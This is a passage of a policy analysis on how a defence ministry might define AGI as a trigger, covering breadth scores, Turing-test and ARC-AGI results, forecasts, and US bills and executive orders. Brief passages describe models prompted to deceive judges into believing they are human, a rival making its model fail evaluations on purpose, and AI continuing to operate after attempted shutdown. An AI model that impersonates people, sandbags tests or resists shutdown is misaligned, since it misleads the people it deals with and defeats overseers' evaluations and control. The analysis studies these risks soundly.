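Burnell and colleagues expect errors of this kind. They note that badly chosen tasks can distort a result, and that an AI can give very different answers when someone repeats a task. They give no scores for real models because good tests do not yet exist for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. They launched a public contest on Kaggle, a data-science competition website, to encourage people to build the missing tests.

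### Whether a model of human abilities fits machines

Factor analysis describes how people differ from one another. If everyone in a study can do something equally well, their scores don't vary, so the method can't detect that ability. A list of abilities drawn from human differences could therefore leave out something that a mind needs but a machine might lack.

Abilities that usually go together in people may also not do so in AI. An employer who hires a good mathematician doesn't check whether the person can remember yesterday's conversation, but GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to keep combining superhuman and subhuman abilities in ways that don't fit human patterns. If they are right, a few good scores are weak evidence about abilities that nobody has tested.

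Hendrycks and colleagues, however, cite two studies which found that many abilities of AI systems correlate highly with the computing power used to train them. Abilities can therefore improve together in machines as well, although this doesn't show that they divide into the same ten groups as in people.

Hendrycks and colleagues' main reply is that people are the only existing example of general intelligence, so any list has to start with them. Burnell and colleagues are more modest, calling their list a starting point and accepting that some human faculties may not matter in machines. They note that AI can already do things people can't, such as sense its surroundings with laser pulses. They also say researchers still have to show how each faculty affects performance on real tasks. A ministry would need that evidence before treating a low score for, say, attention as a sign that a rival's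 system was safe to ignore.

### Whether a notebook counts as memory

An AI system can compensate for a poor memory by saving notes to a file or searching a database, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't count this as memory. They call such workarounds "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to cover for a serious weakness, and they argue that this makes the system look more general than it is. A search tool can find a fact in a document, but in their view it can't replace a memory that absorbs months of experience. They would accept an added module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it learns.

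An October 2025 essay, *a bad definition of agi*, calls this line arbitrary. A model that writes out its reasoning step by step is also using its strength in writing to make up for weaker logic, yet the testers let GPT-5 do that. The essay adds that a future AGI might consist of several parts that are unimpressive on their own, so testers who switch off some of them would be examining only part of the system. Hendrycks and colleagues also make an exception to the rule by allowing search tools for questions about current affairs.

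Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system with its built-in tools, since companies often don't disclose how the parts fit together and customers use them together. They admit that if a model can look up a historical date, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory, and that the same model may seem more or less intelligent depending on the software around it.

Researchers studying how minds work have good reasons to disable the tools. A ministry needs to find out what a rival could do, and the rival's hackers will use tools. If a system can keep an attack going for six weeks by rereading its own notes, it matters little to the victim whether psychologists would call that memory. The ministry should therefore test the complete system on long tasks. It might also record the score without tools, because a system that relies on notes may fail when they become too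 long or somebody tampers with them.

### Breadth under the five tests

Outsiders can measure a system's breadth score if they have full access to it, including the ability to turn off its tools and return to it after two days' worth of other work. A foreign laboratory is unlikely to give them that access.

Agreement is also weaker than a precise figure such as 57% suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues expect graders to produce their own estimates, and let readers decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable. Even people who helped write the definition may not rely on it in a dispute. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. The researcher Gary Marcus, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, objected, but according to Forrester he argued from ten requirements of his own, several of which seemed closer to superintelligence.

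Flexible tasks make the score harder to game because a developer can train a model on a fixed set of questions more easily than on a task description that an evaluator may test in a new way. But the more flexible the tasks are, the harder it is for two evaluators to reach the same score. As with the levels, a government could also deliberately stay below the threshold, in this case by leaving hearing out of its system.

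A breadth score gives no dependable early warning because it is only weakly related to danger. Hendrycks and colleagues separately define "Pandemic AI", which could engineer and produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which could run complex attacks on critical infrastructure. They say either could arrive before or after AGI, so a ministry that waited for a score of 100% might still be waiting long after both existed.

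Under the paper's marking scheme, a system that worked only with text would lose 10 points for vision, 10 for hearing, 8 for the parts of working memory that use images or sound, and 2 for visual patterns. It could score at most 70%, however good it was at everything else. Yet much of the work of breaking into a computer network is reading and writing text, so such a system might still be the best attacker in the world.

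The score also treats very different improvements as roughly equal. Full marks for hearing and speed would have raised GPT-5's total from 57% to 68%, while a complete long-term memory would have raised it to 67% instead. An intelligence service would probably worry more about the memory, because a system that could study one target for months would need much less human supervision. The service could ignore the total and test whether new models remember what they learned last week.

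## Tests of parity with a human being

Definitions based on paid work, levels or breadth all produce a number, so somebody has to choose the value at which action begins. A parity test gives a pass or a fail, depending on whether the machine does something as well as a person. That should suit a ministry that needs its order to take effect on a particular day, but people disagree about what a pass means, as they have with the Turing test.

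### The imitation game

In the full version of Turing's game, a judge exchanges text with a person and a machine at the same time, and both try to convince the judge that they are the human. Turing expected the conversation to range over almost any field of human activity, so a machine would need broad abilities.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this version as a controlled experiment. They recruited 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each judge chatted with both partners for up to five minutes on a split screen, then chose which one they thought was human. The AI systems paused before answering, to imitate reading and typing. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human over 1,023 games. A judge guessing at random would pick it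 half the time.

| System | Given a persona? | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMA 3.1 | Yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMA 3.1 | No | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | No | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 17% | 25% | 21% |

All the language models had instructions to convince the judge that they were human. The persona was an extra passage telling the model to play a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, mostly writes fewer than five words at a time and never ends a sentence with a full stop. Jones and Bergen chose it after trying five prompts on seven models. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate, so one might credit the people who wrote it, rather than the model, with passing the test. Jones and Bergen call this "a distinction without a difference",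 because a developer could train a model to behave that way permanently.

A system passed if judges chose it as the human at a rate not significantly below 50%. This rule is easier to satisfy in a smaller experiment, because a small sample can't reveal a modest difference. Students picked LLaMA with a persona in 49 of 108 games, which is about one standard error below half and could easily be chance, so LLaMA passed. The same rate over 1,000 games would be 2.9 standard errors below half, and LLaMA would have failed. GPT-4.5's pass doesn't depend on this rule, since both groups picked it significantly more than half the time. But an order that refers to "passing the Turing test" would have to specify the number of games.

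It would also have to specify the test's format. An earlier paper, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), reported that GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of games at best. People passed in 66%, so a 50% pass rate was not parity with people in that experiment.

The 2025 result is weak evidence of general intelligence, mainly because the judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the most reliable signs that a partner was human, so a model now has to hide its knowledge to pass. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game measures how humanlike a system seems. They think the practical danger is impersonation, such as tricking people into revealing secrets, although five-minute chats can't show whether a model could keep up a false identity for months.

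People have already proposed harder versions of the Turing test. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) offers a "Turing-AGI Test", arguing that the traditional test can't reliably detect AGI.

### Making coffee and making a million dollars

Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested testing whether a machine can enter an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee, which almost any adult could do. The machine would have to find the kitchen, the coffee, a mug and the water, and work out how the coffee maker operates. This is a good test of a household robot because kitchens vary so much. It would be a poor trigger for a defence ministry, because software could break into every power company in the country without being able to handle physical objects.

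Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed a much harder test in 2023, in which an AI gets $100,000 and has to turn it into $1 million within a few months by selling things online. It would have to research what people want, design a product, deal with manufacturers and run the marketing. Most people would fail, so an AI could match a typical adult at nearly everything and still not pass.

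An AI could also pass this test by luck. The average result of a series of fair bets equals the stake, so the chance of turning $100,000 into $1 million is at most one in ten. A single bet at nine to one gives exactly that chance. If a developer gave 20 copies of an AI $100,000 each and every copy made such a bet, the chance that at least one would end up with $1 million is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The developer could then announce that success without disclosing the other 19 attempts. A serious version of the test would need many runs registered in advance and a rule against gambling.

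Suleyman's test is more relevant to security than Wozniak's, because an AI that could reliably make money without supervision could pay for its own computing power or fund a foreign intelligence service's operations.

### Metaculus and its unresolved questions

Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, tries to avoid arguments by publishing its conditions in advance. To count as "weakly general" AI, a single system must pass an imitation game like that of the Loebner Prize, a former contest for chatbots; solve puzzles about what a pronoun refers to; do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam; and learn an old Atari video game.

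AI models had arguably passed three of the four tests by February 2026. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick credited GPT-4.5 with passing the imitation game, GPT-3 the pronoun test and GPT-4 the SAT, leaving only the Atari game. But Metaculus requires a single model to pass every test. A later model could probably pass all three, but someone still has to run the tests, and companies have little to gain from showing that their best model can play a 1980s game. Later in 2026 the question was still open, and the forecasters' central estimate on Metaculus was 3 September 2027.

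*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) describes the imitation game as the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only one with a human opponent. The contest has lapsed, and a separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), closed in March 2025 with the result "Ambiguous". An order that relies on an outside test could also produce an ambiguous result unless it specifies what happens if the organiser stops running the test.

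The site's stronger question, which drops the word "weakly", requires a two-hour imitation game with judges who are trying to expose the machine. According to Longterm Wiki, which keeps a copy of the question, Metaculus's administrators decide whether a system has passed. The system must also do well on wide-ranging exam questions and programming problems, and assemble a model car. The car requirement makes this a poor warning of cyberattack for the same reason as the coffee test. The conditions may also be too easy. A small Manifold prediction market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that its creator would not feel comfortable calling the system that met them AGI.

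Forecasts can also move quickly when the conditions they are about stay fixed. A March 2026 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* gives an estimate of September 2032. By early December, the estimate was 15 April 2030. A ministry that had tied an order to the forecast, as OpenAI's charter does with its "next two years", would have lost more than two years of expected preparation time in nine months.

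### Chollet's test of learning

François Chollet, an AI researcher, objected in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) to measuring intelligence by skill at all. A developer can buy skill with enough data or built-in knowledge, as chess programs show. Chollet instead defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. For a single task, a simplified version of his measure is:

intelligence = difficulty of generalising / (built-in knowledge + experience)

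Suppose two systems become equally good at a task whose difficulty is 100 units. Both start with 10 units of knowledge, but one needs 10 units of experience and the other needs 990. Chollet's measure divides difficulty by the sum of knowledge and experience, so the first scores 100/20, or 5, and the second 100/1,000, or 0.1. By this measure the first is fifty times as intelligent, though a full assessment averages scores over many tasks. A ministry facing both systems would see no difference in what they could do today, but the first would adapt much faster when the ministry changed its defences.

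Chollet later proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. He and his colleagues have been looking for such tasks since 2019 in a series of benchmarks called ARC-AGI. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes all three versions.

| Version | Task | People | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids | About 30 seconds per puzzle | About 20% in the 2020 contest; 53.5% in the 2024 contest; OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5% that December |
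| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Similar puzzles with several steps | About 300 seconds per puzzle; more than 400 people tested | 24% in the 2025 contest; 91.25% in the 2026 contest |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Explore an unfamiliar game without being told the rules or the aim | Up to about 20 minutes per game; about 500 people tested | Below 1% in March 2026; 99.9% in September; 100% by December |

The foundation reports that people can solve 100% of the tasks in the second and third versions. This is the share that people could solve between them, not a typical person's score.

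The third version measures efficiency by counting moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize originally compared AI with the second-best person on each level and switched to the median after launch. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the original standard rewarded lucky runs. If five people finish a level in 20, 22, 40, 60 and 80 moves, an AI that takes 30 does worse than the second-best person but better than the median. Either standard could reasonably be called human parity.

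Thinking doesn't count as a move, so a model can reason for as long as its budget allows. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, while human testers received about $13 per game before bonuses. The score with the standard software was much lower, and Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the difference to OpenAI's own surrounding software. ARC Prize now publishes both scores because they measure different things, but it expects a future AGI to need only the standard software. According to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% in the December results also depended on its provider's set-up.

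Models may also have learned the first two versions in training. When the foundation tested Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used ARC's code numbers for colours, such as 3 for green, though nobody had mentioned ARC or given it the code. The private puzzles were new to the model, but *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that a developer could generate millions of similar ones and train a model on them. High scores would then partly reflect experience, which Chollet's measure is supposed to discount.

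### Getting easy questions right every time

AI models still fail some easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 of them, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. The best five of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average score fell to 86% when a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each.

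A few errors can sharply lower the consistency score, which is the chance that four answers picked at random from a model's six attempts at a question are all right. If five of the six are right, the model scores 83% on that question for single tries but 33% for consistency, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four leave out the wrong answer. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on consistency.

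It is less clear whether these models fall short of people. Four people tried one question from each group, without tools, and got 90.8% right, which is worse than the best models' single-try scores. Nobody asked them to answer 16 times. If their errors were independent, they would get all 16 right in 21% of groups (0.908¹⁶). People who understand a question probably get its variants right too, so the true figure could be much higher. The choice of questions also favours people, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one model had failed and at least three of the four people had solved.

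AI has almost caught up with humans by Chollet's criterion if one successful try is enough, but may not have if it must succeed every time. Which version matters to a ministry depends on the threat. Someone using AI to search for software flaws can accept a hundred failures for one success, but someone putting it in charge of identifying targets needs it to be right every time, and 73% of the wrong answers in the exam came from misreading images. A ministry could therefore reasonably regard the same model as dangerous when used to attack software and unreliable when used to operate weapons.

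### The argument that AGI is already here

In a *Nature* comment in February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that language models already had human-level general intelligence. They used a common definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can, but dropped requirements that no individual meets, such as perfection or mastery of every field. According to Johnson's article for their university, they graded the evidence in three tiers: ordinary conversation, expert work such as olympiad medals and doctoral-level problems, and revolutionary discoveries. They judged that the best models had reached the first two tiers and that few people reach the third.

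Their main argument is that fairness requires us to judge machines as we judge other people. We can't look inside other people's heads, so we infer their intelligence from what they say and do. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had reached a similar conclusion in 2023, partly because models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much wider range of abilities. His reason was that predicting the next word takes so much knowledge of the world.

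Critics reply that the same behaviour can have different causes. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The two groups often reached the same verdict, but people became less confident when the evidence was thin, while the models tended to stay confident. An intelligence agency should worry about that difference whether or not the agency calls the model AGI.

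The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected more generally in response to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. In principle, an enormous table listing a good reply to every possible message could pass any text-based test, but nobody would call the table intelligent. He therefore thinks it is sensible, not biased, to consider how a system produces its answers. Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* adds that the AI industry has turned Turing's question into a design goal, building systems to display the signs that philosophers meant to look for.

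Among other commenters, Daniel Story pointed out that the *Nature* comment defines AGI by human abilities but dismisses the demand for a body as bias towards humans. Will Conner thought the comment gave too little argument for its claim that general intelligence doesn't require a system to form its own goals. Chen and colleagues accept that current models don't form their own goals, and compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked.

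One of the critics' arguments now looks weak. Quattrociocchi and colleagues played down AI's mathematical results as recombinations of known techniques, and noted that some of the problems had stayed open because they were obscure. But in November 2026 Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem. Kelly and colleagues cite the proof, which was machine-checked. The proof doesn't answer the objection from Joscha Bach, who told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to read the whole internet. Chollet makes a similar point about efficiency.

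The argument about mechanism matters to a ministry mainly because a system's mechanism affects what it will do in untested situations. Maudlin's table would fail on the first message it didn't contain. If models fail in a similar way outside familiar territory, a good test record is weaker evidence of how a rival's AI will perform in wartime than it would be for a human officer. But the *Nature* comment can't supply a trigger even if its conclusion is right. Chen and colleagues hold that there is no "bright line" test for general intelligence and that any exact threshold is arbitrary. By their reasoning, the ministry's order should have taken effect before February 2026, but no particular event would have marked the date.

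### Why passed tests get replaced

After each of these successes, somebody has proposed a harder test. Forrester accuses critics such as Marcus of moving the goalposts, and points out that it wrote down its own criteria in August 2025, a year before Astra. Musser describes an older habit of redefining the boundary between people and machines whenever machines won at chess or Go, to keep the two separate.

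Sometimes, though, the test really was poor. A parity test samples one ability as an indicator of many others. This works fairly well for people, because someone who can discuss poetry, chess and arithmetic can usually learn an office job too. GPT-4.5 showed that a machine can seem human in conversation without having all the other abilities that usually accompany this in people, which is a good reason to stop using the test.

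When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it was being consistent when it later declined to call Astra AGI. Its reason was that the games are closed and predictable, unlike the real world. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, likewise called the result impressive but no proof of AGI. But if no pass would ever count as proof, the test can show only that AGI has not arrived.

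Researchers also build these tests in a way that guarantees AI will seem to be behind. Kelly and colleagues discarded questions that every model they tried could answer, and *ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between AI and people as "definitionally a moving target". A ministry that always used the newest benchmark could wait forever, because each new one is built around what AI can't yet do. The next one may not even be a parity test, since ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and whether AI can repeatedly improve itself, neither of which is easy for ordinary people.

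As with the graded levels, an order that fixes one edition of the test avoids much of the argument over whether the standard has changed. If officials later learn that the test was poor, they should amend the order openly and give the reason, instead of deciding after a system passes that the result didn't count.

### Parity tests as triggers

The five tests give different answers for different parity tests, so a ministry shouldn't treat them as interchangeable.

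| | Imitation game | Coffee | $1 million | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observable | Yes, in any model outsiders can use | Yes, with access to the robot | Profit is visible, but luck may not be | Yes, with access to the model |
| Agreed | Only after fixing the prompt, format and number of games | Mostly | Only after fixing the number of runs | Only after fixing the software and human baseline |
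| Timely | Passed in 2025 | Probably too late for cyberattack | Unclear | From below 1% to 99.9% in six months |
| Tied to the danger | Impersonation only | Hardly | Somewhat, through unsupervised fundraising | Possibly, through fast learning |
| Hard to game | No | Only if the homes are secret | No | Partly; the official games are private |

Parity tests are less timely than graded levels because they give no partial warning before a system passes. The ministry could set a lower threshold on ARC-AGI-3, such as 20%, but it would then be using a score like any other and would have to defend the number.

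A rival could also avoid a pass by letting foreign researchers test its best model with instructions that make it fail, which would be easier than hiding that model or submitting a weaker one. This might take little effort, since GPT-4.5's score fell from 73% to 36% without the passage about the 19-year-old.

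## How laws and government orders have worded AGI

A ministry dissatisfied with all these tests could borrow wording from a government that has tried to write AGI into law. Most of the examples are American and date from July 2025 or later. The defence texts mainly require people to study and plan, so their drafters could leave unanswered some questions that a ministry would have to settle before sabotaging a laboratory.

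### Senator Rounds's bill

*S. 2604*, a bill that Senator Mike Rounds introduced in the U.S. Senate on 31 July 2025, would have required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. It defined AGI as AI systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow systems designed for specific tasks.

This is a breadth definition without a list of abilities. Like OpenAI's charter, it doesn't specify which people to compare the AI with or how many tasks count as "most". The word "potential" adds another uncertainty, because it could describe a system that is finished but not yet in use, one that needs better software around it (as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3), or one that needs more training.

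Suppose a model matches people at 45 of 100 cognitive tasks when its developer releases it, at 55 with better software, and at 80 after six more months of training. It is probably AGI under Rounds's wording, but not under a rule that requires it to match people at most tasks as released. The loosest reading of Rounds's wording would also cover any earlier model that the developer could have kept improving in the same way.

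A trigger based on a system's potential to be AGI would give early warning but raise many false alarms. If one in five of the systems it flagged became AGI, that accuracy would justify studying a rival's laboratory in the earlier example, but not a military strike.

Excluding narrow systems could cause the opposite mistake. A program that a rival built only to break into computer networks would not count as AGI, however good it became.

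These faults mattered little in the bill itself, because the committee would have had to report to Congress by 31 January 2027 whether or not any system had met the definition. It would also have had to analyse the technologies that might lead to AGI, assess adversaries' progress, and write strategies for adopting AGI and defending against it.

### The definition that Congress dropped

Rounds's plan became law in altered form as part of the annual defence act. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) describe this act as one of the few bills Congress must pass every year, which makes it a convenient way to pass rules on AI. They count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the 2026 version. When House and Senate negotiators published their compromise text in December 2025, DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) described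 the new committee as a panel on the military implications of AGI and other advanced AI.

The act became law on 18 December. Section 1535, which provides for the committee, uses the term "artificial general intelligence" several times but never defines it. The text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

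| | S. 2604 | Section 1535 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the committee | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Definition of AGI | Potential to match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks | None |
| Systems that Pentagon policy must cover | AGI | AI more advanced than any existing system, including AI that approaches or achieves AGI |
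| What to assess about adversaries | Their progress towards AGI | Their uses of AI, including any pursuit of AGI |
| Human control | General ethical and policy guardrails | Guardrails, plus ways for people to override AI |
| Meetings | No set frequency | At least once every three months |
| Report to Congress | By 31 January 2027 | By 31 January 2027 |

The phrase "approach or achieve" would be hard to apply in a trigger because "approach" can mean either being close to AGI or only getting closer to it. GPT-5 scored 57% on the ten-ability scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, which put it clearly closer to AGI than GPT-4, but officials could argue for months about whether 57% was close to 100%.

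The phrase also makes "achieve" almost redundant. Nearly every system that achieves AGI will have approached it first, so an order worded this way would take effect at that earlier, vaguer point. "Achieve" would matter only if a rival's AI improved too quickly or secretly for anyone to notice it approaching AGI.

The section has a similar problem where it requires the committee to write policy for AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones. If "existing" refers to December 2025, when Congress passed the act, then GPT-6 Astra, released nine months later, is probably covered. If it refers to the time when someone reads the act, no system can ever be covered, because any system that has been built already exists. The second reading makes sense for a committee that is supposed to look ahead, but it would make a trigger impossible to meet.

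In Section 1535, however, Congress in effect made AGI a planning assumption rather than a trigger. The section's requirements depend only on dates. The Secretary of Defense had to establish the committee by 1 April 2026, and the committee must meet every quarter and report by the end of January 2027. Its mandate expires on 31 December 2027. The committee must recommend measurable goals for the Pentagon's spending decisions and develop ways to counter an adversary's advanced AI, even if nobody ever agrees that AGI has arrived.

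Leaving out the definition therefore prevents disputes about the meaning of AGI from delaying the work. But the members, who include the second-ranking officers of the armed services, may mean different things by AGI. If the Army's member thinks Astra is AGI and the Navy's doesn't, one will be advising Congress on how to use AGI and the other on how to prepare for it. The committee could prevent this by adopting a working definition and printing it in the report.

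### Whether the committee has met

On 3 March 2026, four weeks before the deadline, Senator Jim Banks wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the committee's work. Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026) called the committee "nascent". The Pentagon does not appear to have announced since that it established the committee on schedule or that the members have met.

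The committee's reporting deadline is still almost two months away. If the Secretary set up the committee on time, it should have met at least three times by then. The act requires the Pentagon to publish the unclassified part of the report, so outsiders should eventually learn what the committee has done. Until then, a foreign ministry that wants to copy the wording of section 1535 can't tell how well it works.

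Senator Jim Banks wanted the committee to identify the most influential people in Chinese AI, examine China's security practices, and investigate what sabotage of frontier models might look like. *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presents these questions as part of the competition between the United States and China. The committee could answer all of them without defining AGI.

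### Representative Harrigan's amendment

In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina proposed a much more specific text. The U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" in the Pentagon's AI office. It defines AGI as AI systems that "match or exceed human expert performance across a wide variety of domains". The domains include:

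- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear applications
- cyber offence
- model autonomy
- persuasion
- research and development
- self-improvement

Harrigan's definition differs from Rounds's in three ways. It omits the word "potential", so the system has to perform. It compares the system with experts rather than with people in general. It also replaces Rounds's reference to most cognitive tasks, which would include writing poems and keeping accounts, with a list of abilities that a defence ministry has reason to fear.

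"Including" normally introduces examples, so the amendment doesn't make clear whether a system must reach expert level in every listed domain or only in many domains of some kind. It is also unclear how many domains the list contains. A system that was expert at everything except weapons would qualify in five of six domains if chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear applications count as one, but in only five of nine if they count separately.

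Two of the entries also have no obvious human experts. A tester can compare an AI's cyberattacks with a professional's, but nobody is an expert at "model autonomy", which might mean running a long project without help, or continuing to operate after somebody tries to shut the system down. "Self-improvement" is a little easier to test, since a tester could check whether an AI improves AI models as well as a skilled researcher does.

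The amendment also orders the Pentagon to write its own definitions of "tiers" of AGI, which would guide what the intelligence agencies collect, what the department buys, and national strategy on AI competition. Google DeepMind's levels are an obvious model, but they compare AI with people on cognitive tasks in general. Harrigan's tiers would emphasise the abilities that most affect security, and they add strategic deception and military research to the earlier list.

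However, the tiers conflict with the definition. If every tier is a tier of AGI, and AGI means expert performance across a wide variety of domains, even the lowest tier describes a very advanced system. The agencies would have no tier for a rival's AI that was expert at cyberattack but mediocre at everything else, although they would surely want to collect intelligence on it. The drafter could solve this by calling them tiers of progress towards AGI. The amendment mentions "other forms of highly advanced artificial intelligence" in several places, which might cover such a system, but it doesn't define that phrase.

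The tiers would not trigger action by themselves. They are meant to "inform" requirements, so an official would still have to decide that a rival had reached a tier and then change an order for satellite time or a contract. They are therefore closer to the signposts of *Assumption-Based Planning* than to triggers. The amendment sets no deadline for writing the tiers. The AI office would have 180 days to propose measurable milestones for each of its duties, so it would choose its own deadline.

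Other parts of the amendment would have the Pentagon prepare for an emergency before any finding that AGI exists. It would run wargames on crises caused by advanced AI, then write plans for the government's response, including how to work with AI developers and the companies that own large computing clusters. It would also look for gaps in its legal powers, and would have a year to plan how to work what it learned into existing contingency plans.

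One clause sets a separate threshold by directing the Pentagon to define AI systems with "critical capabilities" that would gravely threaten national security if an adversary acquired or stole them. The Pentagon must also consider protecting those systems as the Department of Energy protects nuclear weapons secrets. A system could meet this threshold without being AGI, apparently because the drafter doubted that the term would cover everything worth protecting.

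An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee can be debated only if the committee allows it onto the floor, so the filing doesn't show wider support. The Senate's version of the 2027 defence bill seems to take a different direction. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of the bill lists rules for reviewing autonomous weapons, security standards for AI agents, a system for deploying agents across the department, and a study of whether soldiers lose skills when they rely on AI. It doesn't list AGI, but it does include a framework for assessing future quantum computers, so the committee was willing to plan for technology that isn't ready yet.

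A summary can omit minor provisions, and negotiators can add wording from either chamber at the end, as they did the year before. But Harrigan's definition is one congressman's draft, and it has no legal force unless it appears in an enacted law.

### The order on "super intelligence"

While members of Congress tried to define AGI, the president changed the official name for AI to "super intelligence", or "SI". *Executive Order 14434*, of 29 September 2026, applies the new name to letters, websites, reports and policy documents. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley, explains that statutes, regulations, contracts and grants already in force keep their wording.

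The meaning also stayed the same. In the order, SI covers whatever an existing statute defines as AI, namely a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" to pursue objectives set by people. The president's January 2025 order on AI relied on the same statute, according to the legal database Counsel Stack. A spam filter meets this definition. Under the government's official usage, an order that took effect "when a rival achieves super intelligence" would therefore have taken effect decades ago.

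Researchers usually place superintelligence beyond AGI. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) describes it as a hypothetical future system that exceeds human-level general intelligence. In new government documents, however, SI is the broad category and AGI would be an advanced kind of SI. The steering committee's report, due in January, may have to use both terms, since the order governs the Pentagon's reports while section 1535 still refers to AGI. Section 1535 also takes its definition of AI from a 2019 defence act, while the renaming order uses a different statute.

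The order could still lead to a new legal definition. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft one for Congress and advise whether it should replace the statutory definition of AI. The deadline was 28 November. No draft appears to have become public by early December, so it isn't clear whether he met it. A draft would not change the law until Congress passed it.

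Before then, on 13 November, the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. In the announcement, the office's head, Cameron Stanley, promised to "harness the full power of sovereign Super Intelligence" for military superiority (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). Existing programmes continued as before. Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts found the name more aspirational than accurate.

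An American reader can look up the order and see that Stanley meant ordinary AI, but a foreign analyst working from a translation might not realise this. If another country had a standing order to act when the United States achieved superintelligence, Stanley's sentence would appear to be official confirmation that it had. The renaming has made American public statements less reliable as evidence of actual superintelligence, which adds to the risk of misjudgement that Mitre described.

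An order should also not depend on an office keeping its name. Section 1535 gives a seat on the steering committee to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, whose office no longer has that title. The Secretary can invite anyone else he considers appropriate, so the change probably does no harm there. Harrigan's amendment avoids the problem by assigning its duties to that officer "or such successor official" as the Secretary chooses. If a ministry's trigger named a single office without such a clause, a reorganisation might leave nobody with clear authority to act.

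CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported that the president announced the group in early October. Its name may suggest legal powers, and its four leaders include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, but it has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

### Bans and tests that use other terms

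Six days before the president signed the renaming order, members of Congress proposed a much heavier legal consequence for superintelligence. Their bill would ban it permanently and create a cabinet-level department to police the AI industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Its sponsors are Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar (Roll Call, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*).

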